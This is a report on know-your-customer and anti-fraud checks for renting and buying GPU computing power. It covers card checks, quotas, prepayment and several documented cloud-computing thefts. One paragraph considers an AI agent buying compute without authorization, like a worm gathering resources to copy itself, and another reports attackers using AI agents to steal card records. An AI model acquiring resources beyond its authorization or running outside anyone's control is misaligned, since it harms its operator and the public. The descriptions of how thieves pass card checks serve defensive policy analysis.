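# Know-your-customer and anti-fraud checks on large purchases of computing power, and whether they would stop fraudulent GPU purchases

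## How large computing power is bought, and the kinds of fraud

Companies that sell or rent out computing power check their customers in two ways. Anti-fraud checks test whether a payment is legitimate. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which come from banking, establish who the customer is before the sale and monitor the customer afterwards. Both have become more important with the growth of AI, because developers train and run most large AI models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that only a limited number of companies can supply in bulk. Governments, especially the United States, have proposed or imposed further requirements to identify customers, report very large computing use and track the chips. Whether those requirements would stop a fraudulent purchase depends on who the buyer is and how they try to get the chips.

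AI developers usually rent large amounts of computing power instead of buying the hardware. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the data centers behind advanced models hold tens of thousands of AI chips and cost so much to build that developers often turn to infrastructure as a service (IaaS). This means renting servers, storage and networks over the internet.

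### Ways to get GPUs

Opening a self-service account at a large cloud such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud takes little more than an email address, a payment card and a few minutes. Card checks and a quota limit new customers to small amounts of computing power at first. The quota is the most an account may use until the provider raises it. For bigger jobs, AWS sells reservations called Capacity Blocks. A customer can book one to 64 servers up to eight weeks ahead, for as long as six months, according to AWS (2026). At eight GPUs per server, one booking can cover up to 512 GPUs. The customer pays the whole reservation fee when booking, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, so a declined card costs AWS nothing. AWS can still lose money if a stolen card is accepted, because the card's owner may dispute the charge weeks later, after the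 machines have run.

Specialist GPU clouds, often called neoclouds, rent out little besides GPUs. Small orders are self-service here too. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* offers clusters of up to 64 GPUs within minutes and without commitment, while customers who want reserved clusters, which run to 10,000 GPUs and more, must talk to sales staff. According to Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*, customers who want a discount for a long commitment must sign up as a company and contact the sales team. CoreWeave publishes hourly prices for most of its machines but none for its newest racks. Providers send these customers to sales staff for commercial reasons, but in practice this is also when a person first looks at the customer. Self-service orders can still be large. At Runpod's cluster rate, 64 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick, cost about $307 an hour, or about $221,000 for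 a 30-day month.

Marketplaces rent out other people's machines. The owners set their own prices, and the platform handles the customer and the money, so an owner may know nothing about the person using the hardware. Marketplaces are also cheap. An H100 that costs $4.39 an hour in Runpod's own Secure Cloud starts at $2.69 in its Community Cloud, where outside hosts supply the machines. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists hourly prices from $1.49 at one marketplace to $6.98 at Azure.

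Resellers buy computing power or chips and sell them on. The original provider then records one customer, though that customer may be supplying hundreds of others. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is the most developed early proposal for know-your-customer checks in this market. It proposes that providers look into customers who rent through a reseller, where relevant.

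Finally, a buyer can buy the hardware outright. Server manufacturers and their distributors sell machines with the GPUs already installed, and dealers sell single cards. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, but nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country. A server seller therefore has to identify a fraudulent buyer before delivery, while a cloud provider can still correct a mistake after the rental begins.

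### What it costs in late 2026

GPU rental prices have risen steeply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from a low of $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that on-demand capacity was sold out across all GPU types. Nebius raised its pay-as-you-go prices for selected chips on October 1, its second increase in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. An example on the AWS price page, dated March 2025, puts the price of four eight-GPU servers for 48 hours at $6,041. The same booking would cost about $9,170 at the October 2026 rate that IntuitionLabs recorded.

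GPU rentals have no single market price. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied market rates for November 28 of $2.95 for the H100 and $10.85 for the much newer B300. The table converts these rates and several list prices to monthly costs, using a 720-hour month.

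| Chip and price basis | Per GPU-hour | 8 GPUs | 1,000 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, market rate (EconoTimes) | $2.95 | $17,000 | $2.1 million | $21 million |
| H100, on demand (Nebius) | $4.50 | $26,000 | $3.2 million | $32 million |
| H100, prepaid at AWS (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $34,000 | $4.3 million | $43 million |
| H100, on demand (CoreWeave) | $8.07 | $46,000 | $5.8 million | $58 million |
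| B300, on demand (Nebius) | $9.50 | $55,000 | $6.8 million | $68 million |
| B300, market rate (EconoTimes) | $10.85 | $62,000 | $7.8 million | $78 million |
| B300, on demand (CoreWeave) | $18.80 | $108,000 | $13.5 million | $135 million |

The figures in the two right-hand columns are only calculations, since buyers of that size negotiate. They also sign longer contracts. In *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*, Stevens (2026) reports that Aran Khanna of the company Archera describes AI buyers being pushed into multiyear GPU commitments. A seller has good reason to study a customer's finances before signing such a contract, but this can show that the customer is able to pay without establishing who the customer is.

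Buying GPUs costs far more upfront than renting them. A single H100 card sold for $25,000 to $35,000 in July, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), and a complete eight-GPU server for $400,000 or more, according to Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive*. At the server price, 1,000 GPUs cost at least $50 million and 10,000 at least $500 million, before the building and electricity. Novaknown's *Nvidia Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that newer systems will cost over 15% more from early 2027. At the November market rate, renting an H100 server continuously for almost two years costs as much as buying one. A thief with a stolen payment card will therefore nearly always rent, while buying suits someone who has the money and wants chips that no provider can switch off.

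### Measuring computing power: FLOP and TPP

Regulators need a measure other than dollars, because prices move. They use two. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP counts the work that goes into an AI model. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose that a training job gets 40% of that out of 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds:

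1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

Ten thousand GPUs would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same month, which is around where legal reporting thresholds begin. Providers can calculate this without looking at a customer's data because, as Egan and Heim note, they bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into FLOP.

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules, describes the speed of the hardware. It is calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, for each number format the chip supports, and taking the highest result. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, so 1,000 H100s have a TPP of 15.8 million, and the 12 million figure in the export rules on rented chips corresponds to about 760 H100s. TPP doesn't account for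 how long the chips are used, so a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a day has the same TPP as one who keeps them for a year, though the second can do 365 times the work.

Most theft happens far below either scale. A thief who runs 64 H100s at full load for a weekend gets less than 10²² FLOP, which is too little to concern a regulator but can still harm the seller financially.

### Four kinds of illegitimate buyer

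A card thief opens a new account with someone else's card, or with someone else's name and documents. When the cardholder notices and disputes the payment, the bank reverses it, which is called a chargeback. In online sales, the seller (here, the computing provider) usually bears the loss, though the bank may bear it if it authenticated the payment. The cardholder loses time, and may also be left with a damaged credit record if the thief stole their whole identity. The provider cannot recover the GPU-hours the thief used, and when GPUs are sold out, it could have rented those hours to an honest customer.

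A hijacker uses a stolen password or access key to enter a real customer's account instead of opening a new one. The provider's earlier checks are still accurate because the company exists and the card works, and years of on-time payment may have earned the account a large quota. The provider bills the account owner and absorbs any part of the bill it forgives.

A buyer who lies but pays in full is harder to see as a fraudster, because no cardholder or bank loses money and the provider makes a profit. The buyer may lie about identity, using a front company (a legally registered firm that hides the real buyer), or about end use, as when a genuine company conceals what it wants the chips for. The harm falls on the public. Egan and Heim were concerned about foreign militaries that use the cloud to access American chips that export controls bar them from buying, and about developers of dangerous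 AI models whom no government knows about. They concede that a provider can collect a statement of purpose but will find it difficult to verify. Heim and colleagues argue that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from everyday use of a finished model, but that a provider cannot see what data a customer trains on without access to the customer's code and files.

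An AI agent, a program that independently carries out tasks over many steps, can also buy computing power without authorization. Egan and Heim raised this in a 2023 footnote, with the example of a model that behaves like a computer worm and gathers computing resources to copy itself. They proposed making sure that every buyer is a legitimate legal entity. This would stop an agent that applies in its own name, but not one that spends through its operator's account, because that account already belongs to a legitimate legal entity. The operator pays if the agent uses the operator's account, and the victims of theft or hijacking pay if it uses stolen cards or hijacked accounts. In either case, the public is at risk if the agent keeps running beyond anyone's control.

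### Protecting the seller and protecting the public

Fraud controls protect the seller's money, while identity rules protect the public, so a customer can easily pass one and fail the other. A front company with enough money will pass any payment check, even if it would fail an identity check. A student with a genuine passport and an overdrawn card will pass the identity check but fail the payment check. Someone who hijacks another customer's account may pass both, because both checks examine the account and don't necessarily verify who is using it.

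The identity checks are modelled on banking. US law requires banks to have a written procedure for collecting and verifying customers' identities, called a customer identification program. Egan and Heim would apply this to computing power by having providers ask corporate customers for proof of incorporation, a registered address and the names of directors, then check the answers against government registries. Banks must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Egan and Heim adopt the US Treasury definition, which covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. Banks examine customers who look riskier more closely. After an account opens, the bank must keep monitoring what the customer does and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. A GPU provider would similarly watch for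 changes in use, such as a customer who signed up for modest use starting to train a large model.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. They expect a much lighter burden for computing power, but only because their scheme would apply above a high threshold, to a handful of customers at a few large providers. That threshold would exclude card thieves and most hijackers.

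The banks' record also suggests that sellers do little checking on others' behalf unless regulators enforce it. Providers of computing power look for bad cards unprompted because bad cards cost them money, but a well-funded front company brings money in. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 sharply increased reports, but it also made customers more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums across days and accounts, a practice called structuring. A buyer of computing power could similarly divide a large project among several accounts or providers. A provider may recognize its own customer under two names, but to spot the same customer at a competitor, providers would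 have to share client information, which US antitrust law may restrict.

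## Card checks and spending limits for new cloud accounts

Cloud providers decide within minutes whether to accept a new customer, based mostly on a payment card. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked how providers verify their customers, and its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule on identifying foreign cloud customers, summarizes the replies. Commenters reported that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, although they normally require an email address and a payment method. Some thought that no rule on identifying customers would work, because malicious customers know how to avoid verification.

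### What each step of a sign-up proves

AWS's *Module 1*, a tutorial on opening an account, allows ten minutes for the whole procedure. The applicant enters a code emailed by AWS, gives contact details and a payment card, and solves a CAPTCHA meant to block automated sign-ups. The applicant then confirms a phone number, either by entering a code sent by text message or by answering an automated call and entering a code shown on the screen. The applicant also chooses between a business and a personal account, but the two work identically, and choosing "business" doesn't prove anything about the customer.

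The two codes prove that the applicant can receive email at that address and texts or calls at that phone number. They don't connect the applicant to the person named on the card, because the applicant supplies both contact details. AWS (2025) describes the phone number as a means of verifying identity, which overstates what the check can prove. Microsoft has a more modest aim for Azure, where the phone number and card are meant to show that account holders are real people and not bots. It refuses internet-telephony numbers (Microsoft, *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account*), presumably because one person can get many of them cheaply.

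A correct card number shows only that the applicant knows the number. The security code, or CVV, is slightly better evidence that the applicant has the card. Card-industry rules forbid sellers from keeping the code after a payment goes through, so a thief who copies a shop's customer database often gets card numbers without codes. However, malicious software on a checkout page can record the code as the cardholder types it. Lambda, a specialist GPU cloud, lists a wrong security code or ZIP code among its reasons for declining a card in *Managing billing*.

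Next, the card-issuing bank compares the billing address with its own records. AWS tells applicants that the addresses must match, and Akamai requires the card to match both the billing contact and the address on the account (*Manage payment methods*). A match shows that the applicant knows the cardholder's address. An online shop could also become suspicious of a different delivery address, but a cloud provider ships nothing and so never gets a delivery address to compare.

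Providers then place a small temporary hold on the card, typically $1. Lambda holds $10, and Google Cloud holds between nothing and $1. A successful hold proves that the card is active and that the bank will approve a small payment, but not that the cardholder agreed or that the card can cover a large bill a month later. Thieves also test cards before using them. *Carding service Jerry's Store leak exposes 345,000 stolen payment cards* (Paganini, 2026) describes a criminal service that apparently existed to check which stolen cards still worked. A card that has passed such a test will probably pass a $1 hold too.

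In 3-D Secure, the strongest of the card checks, the seller's payment page sends information about the payment and the device to the cardholder's bank. If the bank sees little risk, it approves the payment without interrupting the customer. Otherwise it asks the cardholder to enter a one-time code or approve the payment in a banking app. Passing this challenge shows that the applicant controls the cardholder's phone or app, or has persuaded the cardholder to help. When a bank has authenticated a payment this way, it usually bears the loss if the cardholder later reports fraud.

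Genesis Cloud, a GPU cloud, accepts only cards with 3-D Secure, according to Panchal's *Payment Method Requirements for Genesis Cloud Services*. Most providers require this check only when the bank or local law does. AWS customers in India, for example, must supply the security code, pay a refundable two rupees and, at some banks, enter a one-time password. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* found that thieves increasingly intercepted one-time passwords in 2025, especially to load stolen cards into digital wallets. Cloud providers also tend to run the check when the customer adds the card, weeks before the large charge, which is made without the cardholder present. The card network's rules determine whether the bank still bears the loss on that charge.

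Besides these visible steps, providers check the device and the network connection. Lambda treats a purchase as suspicious if it comes through a VPN, which hides the customer's location, and sells only to customers in listed countries. Genesis Cloud by default refuses a card that is already attached to another account, which makes it harder to open many accounts with one stolen card. Providers can use these signals to spot sign-ups that resemble earlier frauds, but they learn little about the individual, since an engineer whose employer requires a VPN looks much like a thief who uses one to hide.

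The provider or its payment processor can combine all of this into a risk score, which estimates how likely the sign-up is to be fraudulent. Low-scoring sign-ups are accepted, middling ones get another check and high-scoring ones are refused. Companies rarely publish their formulas because fraudsters would adapt to them, so honest customers may never learn why they were refused. Dang Toan Thang (2026), in *Can't sign up Azure Free trial*, complained that Azure kept rejecting a valid card even though the $1 hold had gone through. One complaint isn't enough to establish what went wrong, but it does show that a card can pass the hold and still be rejected.

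Few applicants deal with a person. Latitude.sh, which rents out whole servers, reviews accounts manually only in rare cases, according to its *Verifying your account*. Staff are more likely to get involved when a customer asks for a higher limit. Vultr, another cloud provider, then asks for the size of the customer's organization, the intended use of the machines, and a typed name as a signature. A reviewer can notice that a hobby project doesn't need a thousand GPUs, but is still relying on the customer's own description of the project. Identity documents and company records would provide independent evidence, but few providers ask for them at this stage.

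### What providers allow a new account to do

The large clouds let customers open accounts easily but then withhold GPUs. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists a default quota of zero for its two main families of GPU machines. The default for ordinary machines is five virtual processors, the unit AWS uses for quotas. According to AWS, a single server with eight Nvidia B200 chips needs a quota of 192, and the customer must apply separately in each region and describe the intended use.

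Google Cloud offers new customers $300 of free credit for 91 days, but they cannot use it to add GPUs to their machines, and they cannot request a higher quota until they upgrade to a paid account. New paid accounts have a quota that caps their total number of GPUs across all regions. Google lists no standard quota for four of Nvidia's most powerful chips, the H200, B200, GB200 and GB300. To use these chips, customers need a quota for committed use, which means signing up for a minimum amount, or one for preemptible machines, which Google can take back at any time.

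Specialist clouds and marketplaces more often limit spending. Runpod sets a default limit of $80 an hour across everything a customer runs, according to its *Billing overview*. At Runpod's cluster rate, that pays for about 16 H100s, so a new customer can't start with a 64-GPU cluster, even though Runpod sells clusters of that size without a sales call. Vast.ai requires a verified email address and at least $5 of credit before a customer can rent a machine on its marketplace, according to *Sign up and rent your first GPU*.

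| Provider | How a new customer pays | Starting limit | How to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | By card, after use | No GPUs | Request for each region, or automatic increases with use |
| Google Cloud | By card or another method, after use | No GPUs on trial machines, then an overall GPU cap | Paid account, then a request |
| Nebius | By card or, for companies, bank transfer | Default quotas in each region | Request |
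| Runpod | In advance, by card or cryptocurrency | $80 an hour | Account history, or a request to support |
| Latitude.sh | By card, plus a government ID or $100 in credit | $100 on hourly plans | $500 after consistent payments, then the sales team |
| Vast.ai | In advance, by card or cryptocurrency | The customer's balance | More credit |

Providers also differ in which payment methods they accept. Azure, Genesis Cloud and DigitalOcean refuse prepaid cards, and Lambda refuses both prepaid and debit cards. DigitalOcean also refuses virtual cards, but accepts stablecoins (cryptocurrency tied to the dollar) from some customers. Runpod accepts prepaid cards and recommends depositing at least $100 when using them.

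Speed is a selling point in this market, so slow checks can lose sales. In a customer case study by the payment company Stripe, Runpod says that its users start GPU work in under a minute and that the checkout has to keep up. Runpod also uses a Stripe tool that finds and retries payments that banks have wrongly declined. This recovers honest sales, but it depends on the software correctly judging that the bank made a mistake.

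### Why a stolen card can pass

A thief with a complete card record enters a valid card number, the correct security code and the address the bank has on file, and the account has money in it. Until the cardholder notices, the bank and the provider may have no sign of fraud except device signals and how the customer uses the machines.

Monthly billing makes this worse. Suppose a provider charges customers on the first of each month, and a thief opens an account on July 5 and runs GPUs until July 8. The provider charges the card on August 1. The cardholder might notice the charge and call the bank in August, or overlook it and call later. Visa and Mastercard generally allow about 120 days for fraud disputes, so the chargeback could arrive as late as the end of November, almost five months after the thief stopped using the GPUs.

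By the time a cardholder disputes the charge, the computing time is used up, whereas a shop can sometimes stop a parcel on its way. Proof of delivery doesn't help the provider much either, because its logs show only that somebody used the machines, and the cardholder says it was somebody else.

Charging cards more often shortens the delay before fraud is noticed. Lambda bills weekly. Nebius normally bills cards monthly, but attempts a charge earlier if spending reaches a threshold that depends partly on the customer's payment history. If that charge fails, it alerts the provider to a problem. If it succeeds, the cardholder may see it and call the bank while the thief is still using the account. Small holds are less useful as a warning to cardholders, particularly when the amount is zero.

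### The supply of stolen cards

Thieves can get complete card records in large numbers. Recorded Future, which sells fraud intelligence to banks, counted more than 142 million stolen card records for sale on criminal marketplaces in 2025. This was 19% fewer than in 2024, but the records were more useful to thieves. Of those stolen in online purchases, 82% included the victim's email address or phone number, up nine percentage points from a year earlier. Criminals gave away roughly another 142 million records for free, but many of these lacked the name and address needed for an online purchase, so address checks exclude part of the supply.

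Buyers can also find out which stolen cards work. Testing services on Telegram validated at least 27 million cards during the year, according to Recorded Future, and thieves also tested cards at large, ordinary merchants. The same report describes more than 10,500 online shops with malicious checkout software, which probably exposed over 23 million transactions. Because this software copies what the customer types, it can capture security codes that the shop never stores.

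In 2026 thieves began using AI agents to steal card data. The security company Gambit found that one attacker had used AI agents to break into at least 27 companies and steal more than 600,000 card records, 79% of them belonging to US cardholders (Constantin, *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, September 2026). In November, SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) described an exposed server on which an attacker had collected 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors.

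Ordinary card checks would filter out many of the 737,793 stolen cards that SOCRadar found. Only 400,250 had not yet expired, and 184,965, or one in four, came with security codes, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). A provider that requires the security code would therefore block three-quarters of the cards, leaving almost 185,000, less those that had expired. SOCRadar has not seen the cards listed for sale.

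The two AI-assisted thefts together amount to about 1% of the stolen card records that Recorded Future counted for sale in a year. They matter more because they suggest that such thefts cost little, since Gambit put the average cost of scanning a target at about $25. Cloud providers already faced a practically unlimited supply of stolen cards. There is also direct evidence that fraudsters want AI services. Recorded Future observed an attempt to buy access to an AI platform fraudulently at about the time of the first reported espionage campaign that used the platform's AI to coordinate its attacks.

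### How much a stolen card can cost

If stolen cards will sometimes pass, the provider's loss depends on what a new account can do before somebody stops it:

loss = GPUs allowed × hourly price × hours to detection

At $3 an hour per H100, close to the November market rate, a thief who runs eight GPUs for 72 hours costs the provider $1,728. With 1,000 GPUs for the same time, the loss is $216,000.

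| GPUs allowed | Detected after 1 hour | After 72 hours | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $24 | $1,728 | $17,280 |
| 64 | $192 | $13,824 | $138,240 |
| 1,000 | $3,000 | $216,000 | $2,160,000 |

The figures apply if the provider could have rented the same GPUs to someone else, which is realistic while GPUs are scarce. If the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, the provider mainly loses the cost of electricity and the fee banks charge for a disputed payment.

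Since the three factors multiply, a provider can reduce the loss by lowering any of them. Halving the quota saves as much as detecting the thief in half the time, and it's easier because the provider sets the quota, while detection depends partly on what the thief does. Runpod's limit of $80 an hour caps the loss at $5,760 over 72 hours. At AWS, the loss on GPUs is zero until the customer obtains a higher quota, so preventing it depends mainly on how AWS handles quota requests.

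### How many honest customers a check turns away

Stricter screening reduces fraud but also blocks honest customers, who far outnumber fraudsters. If 1% of 100,000 sign-ups are fraudulent, a check that catches 90% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 2% of honest customers would block 900 of the 1,000 fraudsters and 1,980 of the 99,000 honest customers. More than two-thirds of the people blocked would be honest. If only 0.1% of sign-ups were fraudulent, the same check would block 90 fraudsters and 1,998 honest customers, or about 22 honest customers for each fraudster.

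Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the quota for new accounts. Suppose each fraudster would have used eight GPUs for 72 hours. Stopping 900 of them saves about $1.56 million, or $785 for each honest customer lost. A provider that expects to earn more than $785 from a typical new customer would be better off without the check. If new accounts could use 1,000 GPUs, the saving would be about $98,000 per lost customer, and almost any provider would want the check. A provider with a low quota can therefore be less strict about whom it admits, which may be why the large clouds open accounts readily and start them with few GPUs.

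Providers can ask flagged customers to complete a 3-D Secure challenge, pay a deposit or show an identity document rather than refuse them all, and most honest customers will comply. Staff could also review each sign-up, but this is expensive. At ten minutes each, the 2,880 flagged sign-ups in the first example would take 480 hours.

### Quotas, deposits, prepayment and invoicing

Spending controls work even when the provider has misjudged the customer. Different controls protect against different losses and burden honest buyers in different ways.

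| Control | What it prevents | What can still get through | Cost to honest buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | A large loss on one new account | Small thefts, and use of older accounts with high limits | Waiting, and sometimes refusal |
| Deposit | Cheap mass sign-ups | A stolen card that can cover the deposit | Money upfront |
| Prepayment by card | Unpaid bills | Chargebacks | Jobs that stop when the balance runs out |
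| Prepayment in cryptocurrency | Unpaid bills and chargebacks | Customers who hide who they are | No way to reverse a payment |
| Invoicing by bank transfer | Most card fraud | Front companies, and customers who use first and never pay | Delay, and often a minimum order |

Quotas cause the most visible frustration. In *$300 Free Trial is useless without GPU Quota*, a Google Cloud user with a verified billing account describes asking for a single GPU and waiting through a weekend while the trial period ran down. The complaint in *GPU Quota increase beyond 0* is more serious because this customer had a long billing history. Google's system automatically refused every request, and the sales team declined to help with a personal project outside an organization. Posts like these come from people with a grievance, so they cannot show how often quotas hurt honest buyers, but they suggest that individuals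 and small research projects bear more of the burden than companies with a sales contact.

Latitude.sh lets new customers either upload a government ID or deposit $100 in credit, by card or in cryptocurrency. The two options may be roughly equivalent for preventing abuse, since few people will spend $100 on each of many throwaway accounts. But a deposit mainly tests commitment, and it is much weaker evidence than an ID of who the customer is. It also does little to deter a thief who pays with someone else's card.

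Prepayment removes the risk that a customer runs up a bill and disappears. Runpod deducts charges as they arise and stops the customer's machines when the balance reaches zero. It doesn't refund credit or let customers withdraw it, so a thief can't use the account to turn a stolen card into cash. But if the credit was bought with a stolen card, the cardholder can still dispute the payment, and the provider loses the money after supplying the machines. Prepayment by card helps here mostly because the charge is made earlier, which gives the cardholder a chance to notice it sooner. Honest customers have to watch their balance, because a Runpod machine without separate network storage loses its data when the money runs out. They can avoid this by letting Runpod charge their card automatically, which it does at most once an hour.

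Cryptocurrency payments avoid the chargeback problem. SaladCloud, which also rents out GPUs, tells customers that it can neither reverse nor refund them. A provider that cares only about being paid could reasonably prefer cryptocurrency to cards. But regulators can trace a card payment to a bank that has identified the account holder, even if that holder is the victim, while a cryptocurrency payment may not lead them to anyone. Runpod asks customers to complete any required KYC verification before their first cryptocurrency payment, which recovers some of the identity information a card would have provided.

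Invoicing brings the customer into contact with staff. Runpod offers it through its sales team for transactions above $5,000, and SaladCloud asks customers to get in touch about purchases above $150,000. A bank transfer is much harder to reverse than a card payment, and it normally comes from an account whose owner a bank has already identified. But a provider that lets customers pay after use is extending credit, and can lose far more than it would on one stolen card. Invoicing also suits established companies much better than a graduate student who needs eight GPUs the next day.

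Most of these limits rise as a customer builds a record with the provider. AWS raises quotas automatically as customers use more, Runpod raises spending limits according to account history, and Latitude.sh does so after consistent payments. This spares established customers most of the delay, but it also makes their accounts more valuable to hijackers.

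## What recorded thefts of cloud computing show

The largest known thefts of cloud computing were worth millions of dollars, far more than a new account can normally spend. In two cases that ended in prison sentences, the thieves persuaded providers to raise their spending limits and wait for payment. Newer reports mostly describe criminals taking over accounts that already have high limits, which checks on new customers can't prevent.

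### Ho Jun Jia's stolen identity

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, obtained about $5.4 million of cloud computing in the name of a co-founder of the American video game company Riot Games. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024), Ho forged US driving licenses on a criminal web forum in return for access to its VIP section, and acquired the personal data of 70 people. He used some of it to take over the co-founder's online credit card account. The Star (2022) reported after his sentencing that he then changed the email address on that account to a similar one and registered with AWS as the co-founder.

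Card checks could do little about this, because the name and card details were genuine and the card could evidently take very large charges. Any emails from the card company would have gone to Ho. Asking for an identity document might not have stopped him either, since he was already selling forged ones.

The limits on new customers would have kept the damage modest, but Ho tricked the providers into granting him more computing power and deferring his bills, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. Between November 2017 and January 2018, he used the card at least 40 times to buy about $5.2 million of AWS services, an average of $130,000 each time, and he got about $250,000 more from Google. He was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume of data. He persuaded AWS to continue his service even after he had left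 a $1.8 million bill unpaid. That was probably the most expensive mistake in the case, because such a large unpaid bill is a much clearer warning than anything AWS could have learned at sign-up.

AWS suspended the account in January 2018, after repeatedly failing to reach the supposed developer by email about payment. The providers had charged part of the overdue balances to victims' cards, according to SecureWorld, and the developer's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud. A provider that relies on the cardholder to report fraud may wait a long time if the cardholder's employees pay bills as they arrive.

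Ho also tried AWS under another man's name and got only $21 worth of services. It isn't clear whether AWS caught him sooner or he gave up.

Singapore police arrested Ho in September 2019, 20 months after the suspension. In June 2022 a court there sentenced him to ten years in prison on 12 charges, including drug use. He had made no restitution. The cardholder got his money back, which left the providers with most of the loss.

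### Charles Parks and the companies that never paid

Charles O. Parks III, from Nebraska, took more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two providers between January and August 2021. He used a variety of names, but some of the companies behind his accounts were his own. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) names two of them, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. Data Center Dynamics reports that a company in Seattle lost $2.5 million and one in Redmond lost more than $969,000, and concludes that the two companies were probably AWS and Microsoft.

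Like Ho, Parks got providers to raise his limits and defer his bills. The higher service levels included GPUs, according to SecurityWeek. He told one provider that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. Checking a company register would have shown that his firms existed, but not that the story was false. The provider could have learned more from how the machines were used, because thousands of students watching lessons would generate heavy outgoing traffic that rises and falls with the school day, while cryptocurrency mining keeps the chips fully loaded around the clock and sends out very little data.

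An identity check would have been more useful after the first suspension. Reddick reports in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* that Parks set up five accounts at one provider, and twice began using a new one within a day of losing the last for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity." If the provider had recorded each company's beneficial owner, it could have recognized Parks when he next applied. This would have worked only for accounts he opened through his own companies, unless the provider had also checked the names on the other accounts against documents.

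The providers noticed Parks's unusual use and growing debts, but he deflected their questions. Authorities arrested him in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes, with restitution to be decided later.

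Neither man could have made a profit if he had paid for the computing. Parks mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency with $3.5 million of computing, or about 28 cents for each dollar. Ho mined 1,468 units of the cryptocurrency Ether and sold 203 of them for about 350,000 Singapore dollars (roughly US$250,000). At that price, all 1,468 would have been worth about US$1.8 million, a third of what the computing cost. A provider that sees a customer mining at ordinary cloud prices can therefore suspect that the customer either has a bad business plan or doesn't intend to pay.

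### PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts

Another group used a very large number of small accounts. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, a January 2023 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a South African group that it calls Automated Libra. The group opened more than 130,000 accounts on services such as Heroku and GitHub, which offer developers free or limited computing, and used them to mine cryptocurrency. At its peak in November 2022, it created three to five GitHub accounts a minute.

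The group's software got past the checks meant to prove that a person was signing up by solving GitHub's CAPTCHA and reading the emailed codes automatically. Some accounts probably had fake or stolen card details, and the group abandoned those accounts when the bill arrived. Unit 42 traced the activity back to August 2019, so it had lasted more than three years. Unit 42 reported no arrests.

Low limits seem to have worked much better than the sign-up checks. One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was $190. If all 130,000 accounts had owed that much, the total would have been about $25 million, but many were free accounts that could run up little or no debt. Unit 42 suspects the group left larger balances elsewhere, so the real total is unknown. Even so, the group had to automate every part of its operation because each account was worth so little.

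AI companies now face a similar problem with free trials. In May 2026 Stripe estimated that one in six new sign-ups at AI companies came from thieves who wanted tokens, the small pieces of text that companies count to measure and bill the use of their models. Free-trial abuse had more than doubled in six months (Roberts, 2026, *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking*). Some thieves use the tokens themselves and others resell them. Okta, which sells login software, also links fraudulent sign-ups to a gray market in AI accounts, where customers want lower prices or access that providers deny them.

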